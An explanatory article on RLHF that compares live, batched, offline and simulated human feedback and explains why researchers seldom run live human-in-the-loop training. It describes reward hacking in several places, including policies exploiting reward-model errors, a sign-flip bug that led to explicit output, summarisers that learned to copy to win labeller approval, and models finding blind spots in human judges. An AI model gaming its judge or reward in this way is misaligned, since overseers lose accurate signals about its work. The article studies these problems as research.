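# Why alignment researchers avoid live human-in-the-loop training in practice

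## What live human-in-the-loop training is, and what is used instead

In live human-in-the-loop training, people judge an AI model's outputs while training is still running, and their judgements change what the model does next. Many proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, assume this kind of training, but published studies seldom use it. Most researchers use human judgements collected in separate rounds or before training began, or they have a program or a second AI model judge the outputs instead.

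These arrangements are all versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number that grades the attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. In a game, the number can be the score. Nobody can write a formula that grades a summary or a poem, so RLHF derives the number from human choices. RLHF is best known for helping to turn language models, which by themselves only continue a text, into assistants such as ChatGPT.

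### The procedure step by step

Summarising Reddit posts has been a common test task for RLHF since 2019. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a short post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He is nervous and wants tips.

Training starts from a language model that has learned to write passable summaries by imitating human-written ones. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Here the situation is the post and the action is the summary. RLHF then goes as follows.

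1. The policy writes two summaries of the post. It picks its words partly at random, so the two differ. Summary A mentions the first date, the bicycle ride and the nerves. Summary B mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring.
2. A person reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one, say A. People find a choice easier than a mark: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed early on that their judges struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale.
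3. After some thousands of choices, the researchers fit a reward model. This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number. Fitting adjusts it until the summaries that people chose tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The policy writes many more summaries, the reward model scores each of them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. No person reads these summaries.

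The reward model is used to save human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered using people's answers directly as the reward, but judged that this would take too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarising policy on two million sampled summaries, scored by a reward model trained on about 60,000 human choices.

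A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what its human judges saw. If the policy drifts far from that, it may find odd summaries that score well and read badly, a case of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score through flaws in the scoring. The usual guard is a deduction. If π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to summary y of post x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under the model from which training started, the policy receives the reward

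R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how much straying costs.

### From choices to scores

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person picks A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Fitting changes the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If the person picks B, fitting moves the two scores toward each other or reverses their order.

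Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Comparisons therefore can't show how good a summary is in absolute terms, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but real judges sometimes err whatever the gap. The team therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

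### Who answers, and when

The four steps don't specify who makes the choice in step 2 or how often the researchers return to it, and the arrangements differ in these two respects.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | When | Whose outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live human feedback | People | Throughout training | The current policy's |
| Batched feedback | People | In rounds, with retraining in between | Mostly those of the latest retrained policy |
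| Offline data | People | Before training only | A fixed collection, often from other models |
| Simulated person | A program or model playing the part of a person | At any of these times | Any of these |
| AI feedback | An AI model, as the intended judge | Before or during training | Any of these |

For live training, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. The policy played a video game or moved a simulated robot and kept adjusting to increase its predicted reward. A person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. The reward model kept refitting to all the answers so far. Ziegler and colleagues used the same approach to train a policy to summarise Reddit posts. Their labellers chose the best of four summaries instead of two, because most of the work is reading the post, and four summaries make better use of that reading. The software kept at least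 1,000 questions waiting with the labellers, paused training whenever the answers fell behind a preset schedule, and refitted the reward model 19 times during training. The labeller who gets the beach post therefore sees summaries from roughly that day's policy, and the choice soon affects how the policy summarises other posts.

Strictly, feedback is live if the model has learned from almost all earlier judgements before it produces the next outputs to be judged. Some lag is unavoidable. Ziegler and colleagues refitted after every few thousand judgements, which meets the definition loosely, and more closely late in training, when a few thousand judgements are a smaller share of the total.

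**Batched.** A year later Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, replaced the live loop with rounds. In each round they sent labellers a large batch of pairs, fitted a reward model to all the choices collected so far, and trained a policy on it before sending the next batch. The beach post would go out with summaries from sources including the current policy, the starting model and the man who wrote the post. A labeller's choice doesn't affect the model until the round ends. *Learning to summarize* calls this "the offline setting", but "batched" is more accurate because the model changes between rounds. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) follows a similar pattern for whole books. In commercial work, data vendors typically deliver choices in weekly batches, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

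*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) implements both arrangements. Its batched version retrains after every 25,600 choices, while its online version adjusts after every 64. The difference affects whether the outputs people judge are on-policy, meaning that the model in training produced them in its current state. Outputs in a live loop are on-policy apart from the lag, whereas those in a batched one are on-policy only when the round begins, because the model then moves away from them. Lambert notes a looser usage, in which any output from the current family of models counts as on-policy.

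Offline training uses judgements that have already been collected. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, released 64,832 of their comparisons, which anyone can now train on. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used them for the human-feedback half of their study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), so choices that labellers made for OpenAI by 2020 helped to train a Google model in 2023. No person judged the Google model's own summaries during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally defines a fixed log as one where every output comes from the starting policy π₀. In the online version, the outputs of round t come from a policy πₜ that depends on the first t − 1 observations, so earlier answers affect what the next judge sees.

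Offline work often drops the reward model as well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the policy trains directly on the stored pairs. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score with η log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where η is a constant, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

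A **simulated person** is a program that answers in place of a human, so that researchers can test a method meant for people without hiring any. Christiano and colleagues already used one, a "synthetic oracle" that looked up the true game score and picked the clip with more points. Text has no true score, so a large reward model takes its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this the "gold" reward model and cites the expense of human labels as the reason for using it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses a gold reward model for the Reddit task, and *AlpacaFarm* (2023) provides simulated annotators for general use.

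Stand-ins for people differ in how they choose between two outputs. Asghari and colleagues have a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro score both outputs, use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability, and draw the answer at random with that probability. With scores of 2 and 1, their simulated person would pick summary A of the beach post 73 times in 100. The one in *Scaling Laws* always picks the output with the higher score, so it would pick A every time. The loop of Asghari and colleagues, which has no person in it, updates after every 64 choices, far more often than the one Ziegler's team ran with people.

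**AI feedback.** Researchers can also use an AI model as the intended judge rather than as a stand-in for people, though the training setup can look the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues show a language model a post and two summaries of it, ask which summary is better, and train a reward model on the answers. In a second variant, the language model replaces the reward model and scores each new summary from 1 to 10 during training.

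### Uses of people that are not live training

A paper with "online RLHF" in its title may involve no people at all, because the word "online" doesn't specify who gives the feedback. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into offline, with a dataset gathered beforehand, and online, where "additional preference data can be collected adaptively". That definition leaves open where the additional data comes from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online" to mean training on samples from the current policy. By that definition, step 4 of ordinary RLHF is online even if people made their last choices years ago.

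Human evaluation is also different from live human-in-the-loop training. After training their models, Lee and colleagues had people rank the summaries that the different policies wrote. They based the paper's conclusions on these rankings but didn't use them to update any model.

In products, "human in the loop" often means that a user must approve an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, before the agent takes them. If the user refuses, the action is blocked, but the model stays the same unless someone uses the refusal to train it.

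Logged clicks are the hardest case for outsiders to classify. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many services put a thumbs-up button under each reply. Lambert observes that some applications use such choices to train later models, while others use them only to measure how models compare. A company that trains on the clicks later, such as the next month, is doing batched training with its customers as labellers.

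### Why oversight proposals assume a human judge

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual approach is to give the human judge help, often from AI systems, so that the judge can accurately assess work they could not check alone.

Step 2 of RLHF assumes that a person can tell which output is better. This is reasonable for a summary of a Reddit post, but much harder to meet for a summary of a whole book, because checking it properly means reading the book. In *Recursively Summarizing Books*, a model first summarises the parts, and the person then compares summaries of a larger section using those part-summaries as the source text. Ziegler and colleagues had such cases in mind when they wrote that one reason to study language is that an AI system may have to communicate with people to help them supply a more accurate training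 signal. They cite three proposals from 2018, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

Such proposals assume human judges during training for two connected reasons. First, the models that help the judge change during training. A model learning to argue well needs a verdict on the argument it has just made, which a dataset of verdicts on earlier arguments does not contain. Second, the proposals depend on a person with this help judging correctly even while training pushes a model to win that person's approval. Human judges have particular blind spots, and a model under that pressure may find them. A simulated judge has blind spots too, but they may not be the same ones.

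Live training with people is the natural way to test much of what alignment researchers propose, and it has been technically possible with video games since 2017 and with language since 2019. Yet Dong and colleagues found that open-source RLHF projects in 2024 were "still largely confined to the offline learning setting". They called online human feedback "usually infeasible" for groups with limited resources and had a model give the feedback instead. Lambert, writing in late 2026, reports that many new teams leave out human data altogether. Live training with people is rare in published alignment research, perhaps because fresh human answers add too little to justify the effort. Or perhaps they add a good deal, but delay, cost, ethics review and the difficulty of repeating a study with people in it have kept researchers away. In that case, those obstacles may also have influenced which oversight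 methods were developed.

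## Deciding whether a live loop is needed: what fresh feedback adds

Anyone can download the human preference comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released and start training a summarising model the same day. A live study needs labellers, software and a budget before it collects any feedback, so it makes sense only if training on the fixed dataset would produce a clearly worse model. Most experiments since 2024 suggest that it would, but nearly all of them used AI models as judges, so it is unclear how much a live person adds.

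### Why old comparisons stop fitting

Suppose the labellers who read the beach post saw only short summaries and usually chose the more detailed one. A reward model fitted to their choices will score detail highly. The policy then writes more and more detailed summaries, until it retells almost the entire post. No labeller compared a summary like that with a short one, so its high score is extrapolated from comparisons between short summaries and is probably wrong.

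The penalty for straying from the starting model is meant to limit such drift, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that policies trained with this penalty still exploit the reward model. The reward model's errors tend to occur at high scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the starting model, whose outputs mostly deserve low scores and so provide few examples of excellent work.

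*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how well a small preference model, serving as the reward model, predicted a larger model's choices between pairs of the policy's outputs at each stage. The larger model's choices were treated as correct. The preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. The policy's outputs, as graded by the larger model, first improved and then got worse.

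New judgements on the latest outputs can repair the reward model. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. The fitted reward models improved each round, most when the team kept all earlier comparisons in the data. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figure of three rounds is a rough guide.

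Dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed dataset may contain too few of the outputs that matter. Theorists use "coverage" to describe how well the data represents those outputs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines it through the spread of the outputs' features. A simple upper bound on this measure is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the ideal policy and its probability under the policy that produced the data. If the ideal policy would write summary A one time in ten and the starting model writes it one time in a thousand, the ratio for A is 100, and labellers would read about a thousand of the starting model's summaries before finding it.

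Let C be this coverage number, where higher is worse, and ε the error the researcher will accept. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to the starting model's outputs needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² comparisons. A learner that draws each batch from its latest policy needs about C × ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, C is multiplied by 10,000 for the first learner and 4.6 for the second. The difference arises because training on the first batch makes the policy produce good outputs more often, so the next batch is more informative.

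The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, that policies have a simple mathematical form and that batches are large enough. It doesn't assume a human judge, or a live loop, since the policy changes only between batches. The same paper describes a way to choose pairs, partly before training begins, that needs only two rounds.

### The largest reported gain

The most striking figures for learning from fresh outputs come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Asghari and colleagues started from Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt the model wrote two answers and the judge picked one, in batches of 64 prompts. The team compared four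 algorithms:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the answers. The team fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the policy on its scores.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches, the team trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the answers for the next 400 batches.
- **Online.** Both models change slightly after every batch, and the updated policy writes the next 64 pairs.
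- **Information-directed exploration.** This is the online algorithm with a rule for choosing which pair to show the judge.

The policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each estimate the chance that one answer would beat another, and the algorithm picks the pair on which their estimates vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The least useful was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a judge's choice would reveal at most a preference in wording.

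Online training also tended to collapse, with performance rising for a while and then dropping sharply. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal. The usual signal is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an answer beats its rival. It is positive for the likely winner and negative for the likely loser.

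Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline algorithm at 200,000, a gain of more than ten times. Some of that gain comes from choosing more informative comparisons and some from using fresher outputs. An online loop can still choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good answer and two bad ones in which an existing online algorithm can keep comparing the two bad ones for an extremely long time. The paper's remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

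The paper's best-known number, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to their results, where w is the win rate against the starting model after n choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. Extended far enough, the curves imply that information-directed exploration with a million choices would equal offline training with a billion. No one has collected either amount for this experiment. The offline curve has to stretch from 200,000 choices to a billion, a factor of 5,000, and over that distance a small error in b changes the answer enormously.

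The simulated person based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than a human, answered all the questions. It also graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have scored well. Its choices exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model uses to predict them, whereas human choices are messier. In the simulator's favour, it had learned from real human feedback and is much larger than Gemma, so its choices are hard for the smaller model to imitate. The tenfold gain is good evidence that a fast loop can reduce the number of judgements needed, but it is unknown whether the saving would be as large with people in the loop.

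### How DPO made fixed data convenient

The offline algorithm in that experiment still needed a reward model, but DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the short derivation of DPO.

RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average reward after the deduction for straying from the starting model π₀. For any reward r, that best policy π* has a known form:

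π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β sets how much straying costs, as before. The formula takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies up those of high-reward outputs, and divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same post, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The remaining terms are probabilities that a language model can compute. With the policy in training put in place of π*, the loss for a chosen output c and a rejected output d is

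L = −log σ(β log[π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log[π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

A research group can therefore train on a file of old comparisons without generating any text. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss also has the advantage of working whichever model wrote the outputs. Kim and colleagues say that DPO datasets usually stay fixed because human feedback is slow and expensive.

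However, DPO's loss depends on the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected outputs, and that gap can widen without the policy writing anything better. Tang and colleagues saw this with IPO, a close relative of DPO. During offline training, the policy got better at telling chosen outputs from rejected ones, even as the chosen outputs became less probable. Policies trained online wrote better outputs, although they were worse at telling chosen from rejected.

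### What the controlled comparisons found

Tang and colleagues investigated why online training does better even without extra information about preferences. They used four public datasets, including the Reddit summaries, and had a large model relabel them. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a preference model to the same pairs and used it to judge the policy's new outputs during training. Both policies used the same loss. At equal distances from the starting model, the online policy generally performed better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Online training used more compute, which the comparison did not account for.

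The team then tested several explanations. They saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it and used it as a fixed dataset. On three of the four datasets, training on it was hardly better than training on the original pairs, even though the same data had worked online. A little shuffling did no harm, so the outputs need not be fully up to date. High-quality pairs written by the finished online policy barely helped either. Pairs with at least one output from the starting model worked better, presumably because they were close to what the policy was writing when offline training began. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning output, training on the shuffled data matched online training, so the order of the data may matter mainly for losses like DPO's.

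At Meta, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the model that generated answers for training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using a reward model to rank its answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the model won 27.3% of the time before this training and 53.2% after offline training, in which the generating model was never updated. Updating the generating model at every step raised the win rate to 83.1%, and updating it every ten steps gave nearly the same result, 81.6%. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, even updating it only every hundred steps caused no measurable loss.

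The ten-step result is encouraging for anyone planning to use human labellers. One pass through the 1,000 training prompts took 32 steps, so ten steps cover roughly 300 prompts. Labellers could judge those 300 pairs as a batch while training pauses. However, the result comes from a model judge, and the team warns that a refresh every hundred steps was unstable on the chat task.

Fresh outputs can also be the wrong choice. Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds, each round on either stored outputs or the model's own, and used the same preference model to label all the outputs. In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval from its own outputs and 3.1 from stored ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own outputs and 12.7 from stored ones. But after that first round on stored outputs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own outputs and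 3.0 from more stored ones. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when it began with its own outputs.

They explain the pattern by splitting training into two stages. A model that has learned little about the preferences needs varied examples, which its own outputs don't supply. Once it writes reasonably well, it learns more from comparisons between its own better attempts. This explanation fits the results, but they cover only three models. Theoretical work doesn't find one method always best either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

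### Getting the advantage without a loop

Several groups have tried to keep the benefit of online training while doing less of it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes one compromise, in which the current model writes a batch of outputs before training starts or resumes, and a judge labels them before they are mixed with older data. The judge is then needed once per batch instead of throughout training.

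Song et al. (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, beat DPO without collecting any new judgements. Their method, HyPO, learns preferences from stored pairs and uses fresh outputs only to measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, changed how outputs were paired, so that some pairs set a probably good output against a probably bad one. This improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

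*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) is the most direct attempt to recover the online advantage from offline data. It makes two changes to losses such as DPO's. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model, π₀ in the formula above, with a recent copy of the policy. It also caps how much the probability of any one token (a word or part of a word) can count for or against an output. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary online training reached win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and one version ran more than six times faster than its online counterpart.

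Liu and colleagues derive the changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They concede that the theory may not apply to generated text, but the measured improvement doesn't depend on the derivation. The data matters more, since results were clearly worse on the quarter of the dataset that the starting model was least likely to have written. Like Tang's experiments, this suggests that offline data works best when it resembles what the model would have produced. It also means the method can't make up for a lack of judgements on kinds of output missing from the stored data.

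### Fresh outputs and fresh judgements

"Online feedback" can mean fresh outputs (new text from the current model) or fresh judgements (people's new answers about that text). A live loop provides both, and researchers often credit the combined improvement to "online" training. But a researcher can obtain the two separately. Only fresh human judgements require a live person, since a model can judge fresh outputs.

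| Work | Fresh outputs? | Who or what judged them during training |
|---|---|---|
| Song et al. | Yes | Nobody |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | A preference model fitted to the stored pairs |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Yes | An existing reward model, or a program for mathematics |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | An existing preference model |
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, in four rounds | A simulated person, then reward models fitted to its answers |
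| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | A simulated person, and a reward model fitted to its answers |
| Anthropic and Meta, in building assistants | Yes, about weekly | Crowdworkers, and reward models fitted to their answers |

The online gain in Tang's experiment came from fresh outputs alone, because the preference model was trained only on the stored pairs. Wolf and colleagues came closer to testing fresh judgements, since each of their rounds brought new answers from the simulated person and made the fitted reward model more accurate.

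There is less evidence from studies with real people. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the Llama 2 team at Meta gave crowdworkers updated models roughly once a week, and human evaluators found significant improvements. But the new outputs and the new human answers arrived together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of that work, RLHF tended to improve large models on standard benchmarks and make small ones worse. The paper notes that the human feedback concerned outputs from 52-billion-parameter models. The small models may have done worse partly because people had judged a different model's text, although size alone could also explain it. Ziegler and colleagues had already compared live and offline collection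 with human labellers in 2019.

The value of a fresh human judgement depends on how often the automatic judge is wrong about the policy's current outputs. A simulation can't measure this, because it treats the simulated person's judgements as correct by definition, however strange the outputs become. A real AI judge can be wrong, and training pushes the policy towards whatever that judge overrates. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. Generating fresh outputs didn't prevent this, because the same reward model scored all of them. The team had to correct for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep.

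### When a live loop is worth attempting

A researcher can find out fairly cheaply whether a project needs live people. If the starting model is weak, it should first train on stored comparisons, as Zephyr did. After that:

1. Take a few hundred pairs of outputs from partway through a training run and have people compare them. If the reward model predicts these choices about as well as it predicts the older ones, the stored human judgements are still good enough, and the reward model can score fresh outputs.
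2. If its accuracy has dropped, test a stronger AI judge on the same pairs. If that judge agrees with the people about as often as they agree with each other, let it label the new outputs, and repeat the check later in training.
3. If no available model is good enough, collect human answers in rounds. The results from Wolf and from Lanchantin suggest that a few rounds, or a refresh every few hundred prompts, may capture most of the benefit.
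4. Attempt a live loop if the answer to the research question could change between rounds. A study of whether a model learns to exploit its human judge is one example: a policy may find a weakness in the judge, and the judge may notice and adapt, long before the next round begins.

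## Keeping the loop running: delay, software and debugging

In a live loop, if people answer slowly, the model either waits or trains on old judgements. Researchers had live loops working for games and simulated robots by 2017. OpenAI used one with a language model in 2019 and got better summaries than from offline training, but then decided to stop using it. Its researchers complained more about hard-to-debug software and bad labels they discovered too late than about waiting.

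### Early loops with games and robots

TAMER, an early system for live human training, learned from a person who watched it act and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained it to play Tetris and nineteen trained it on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. TAMER fits a model that predicts how much the trainer would approve of each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It updates the model after every key press, so one press can change the next action.

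The delay that mattered here was the trainer's reaction time. In Tetris the program made less than one move per second, and a trainer could judge each move before the next. In Mountain Car it acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer had seen a bad move and pressed a key, the car had made several more. Knox and Stone therefore divided each key press among the recent actions. If f is the probability density of the trainer's reaction time, an action that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it gets the share

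cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action. For Mountain Car they assumed that reaction times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose the press comes just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted, so it gets nothing. The action before it gets 25% and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program learns nothing from silence, because a trainer who presses no key may be satisfied, distracted or gone.

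Knox and Stone's Tetris program cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by its third game. Other algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about 15 minutes of training after 10 minutes of practice. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program would not get any better.

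A neural network needs far more practice at an Atari video game than anyone can watch. In Christiano and colleagues' loop, the reward model scored that practice, so the policy could keep training without waiting for people to answer. People answered 700 questions for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. This was well within the roughly one day of computing that an Atari run took. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 questions themselves in less than an hour.

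The timing of the answers still mattered. The team wanted many answers early, when the reward model was untrained, and fewer later, with the rate halving each time training doubled. The contractors didn't keep to this schedule, and one robot's progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from it. On the Atari games, training on human answers often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the synthetic oracle. The paper gives human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling as possible reasons. Labelling unevenly is a problem because a burst of answers covers only the situations the policy is in at that moment.

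The team also tested collecting all the answers at the start, using the oracle in place of people. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same rally over and over.

### OpenAI's experiment with language

Ziegler and colleagues took this design to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Besides summarising Reddit posts, it had to summarise news articles and to continue passages from books in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. To keep labelling and training in step, the software required a minimum number of labels before each training episode, meaning each output that the policy wrote and received a reward for:

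l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/M)²)

Here n is the episode number, M is the total number of episodes (two million), N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final number of labels. Halfway through training, n/M is ½ and the bracket equals ¾, so three-quarters of the labels due during training must already have been collected. Like the earlier team's schedule, this one requires most of the labels early.

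For each task, the team also trained an offline policy with the same number of labels, but only on outputs from the starting model. Labellers then compared the two policies' outputs on 1,024 texts per task, and a majority vote of three labellers decided each comparison.

| Task | Labels per policy | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
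| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The style tasks were easy to learn. Offline policies trained on 20,000 labels were hardly better than those trained on 5,000, so fresh labels could add little.

The summarising results are less reliable than they look. On news, the online policy also scored about three points higher on ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise, because training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with people. The human comparisons are noisy too. On Reddit, labellers preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, which is nearly as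 large as the online advantage and has no good explanation. The comparison between online and offline training was also somewhat unfair to the offline method. The team expected to need live data, so it asked for fast answers in the offline experiments too, and gave up the slower, more careful checking that offline collection allows.

### Why the team gave up the live loop

The first complaint was that the software slowed development. Collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran together as one distributed system, and a bug in any of the three broke the whole run. The team released code only for the offline case, so anyone who wanted to repeat the live version had to rebuild the distributed system themselves.

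The second problem was finding faults in the learning itself. If summaries get worse from one day to the next, the cause is hard to isolate because the labellers, the reward model and the policy have all changed. With a fixed dataset, a researcher can keep refitting the reward model on the same labels until the fault appears. Ziegler's team often had to switch a live job to offline, find the problem and switch back, then repeat this when the next problem came up.

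In one well-known bug, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the outputs labellers liked least. That would normally produce gibberish, but the text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the penalty for straying from the starting model. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. An offline run could have failed in the same way, but a live run at least has people reading the outputs. The paper suggests giving them a way to halt training, like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

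The third complaint was about quality control, and these problems damaged the results most. The labelling company Scale AI hid test questions with agreed answers among the real ones and removed workers who did badly on them. In a live loop, the reward model may already have learned from a worker's answers by the time the worker fails the test questions. The test questions also used outputs from the starting model. As the policy changed, its outputs looked less like them, so in principle a worker could tell which questions were tests. Ziegler's team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

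The summaries show the harm this did. The online policies had become what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, choosing sentences from different places and skipping greetings. Labellers preferred these to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But on both tasks they preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences to the trained policy.

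Copying was a sensible response to the instructions, which told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per task, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each task for the starting model. Copying is also quick to check, and some labellers may have used it as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The researchers wanted summaries in the model's own words, but they write that the live setting made quality control harder and that they failed to catch the problem. More live feedback wouldn't have helped, since the same labellers would have kept rewarding copying. These labellers also judged the finished policies, so the 64% and 65% partly measure how well each policy had learned their habits.

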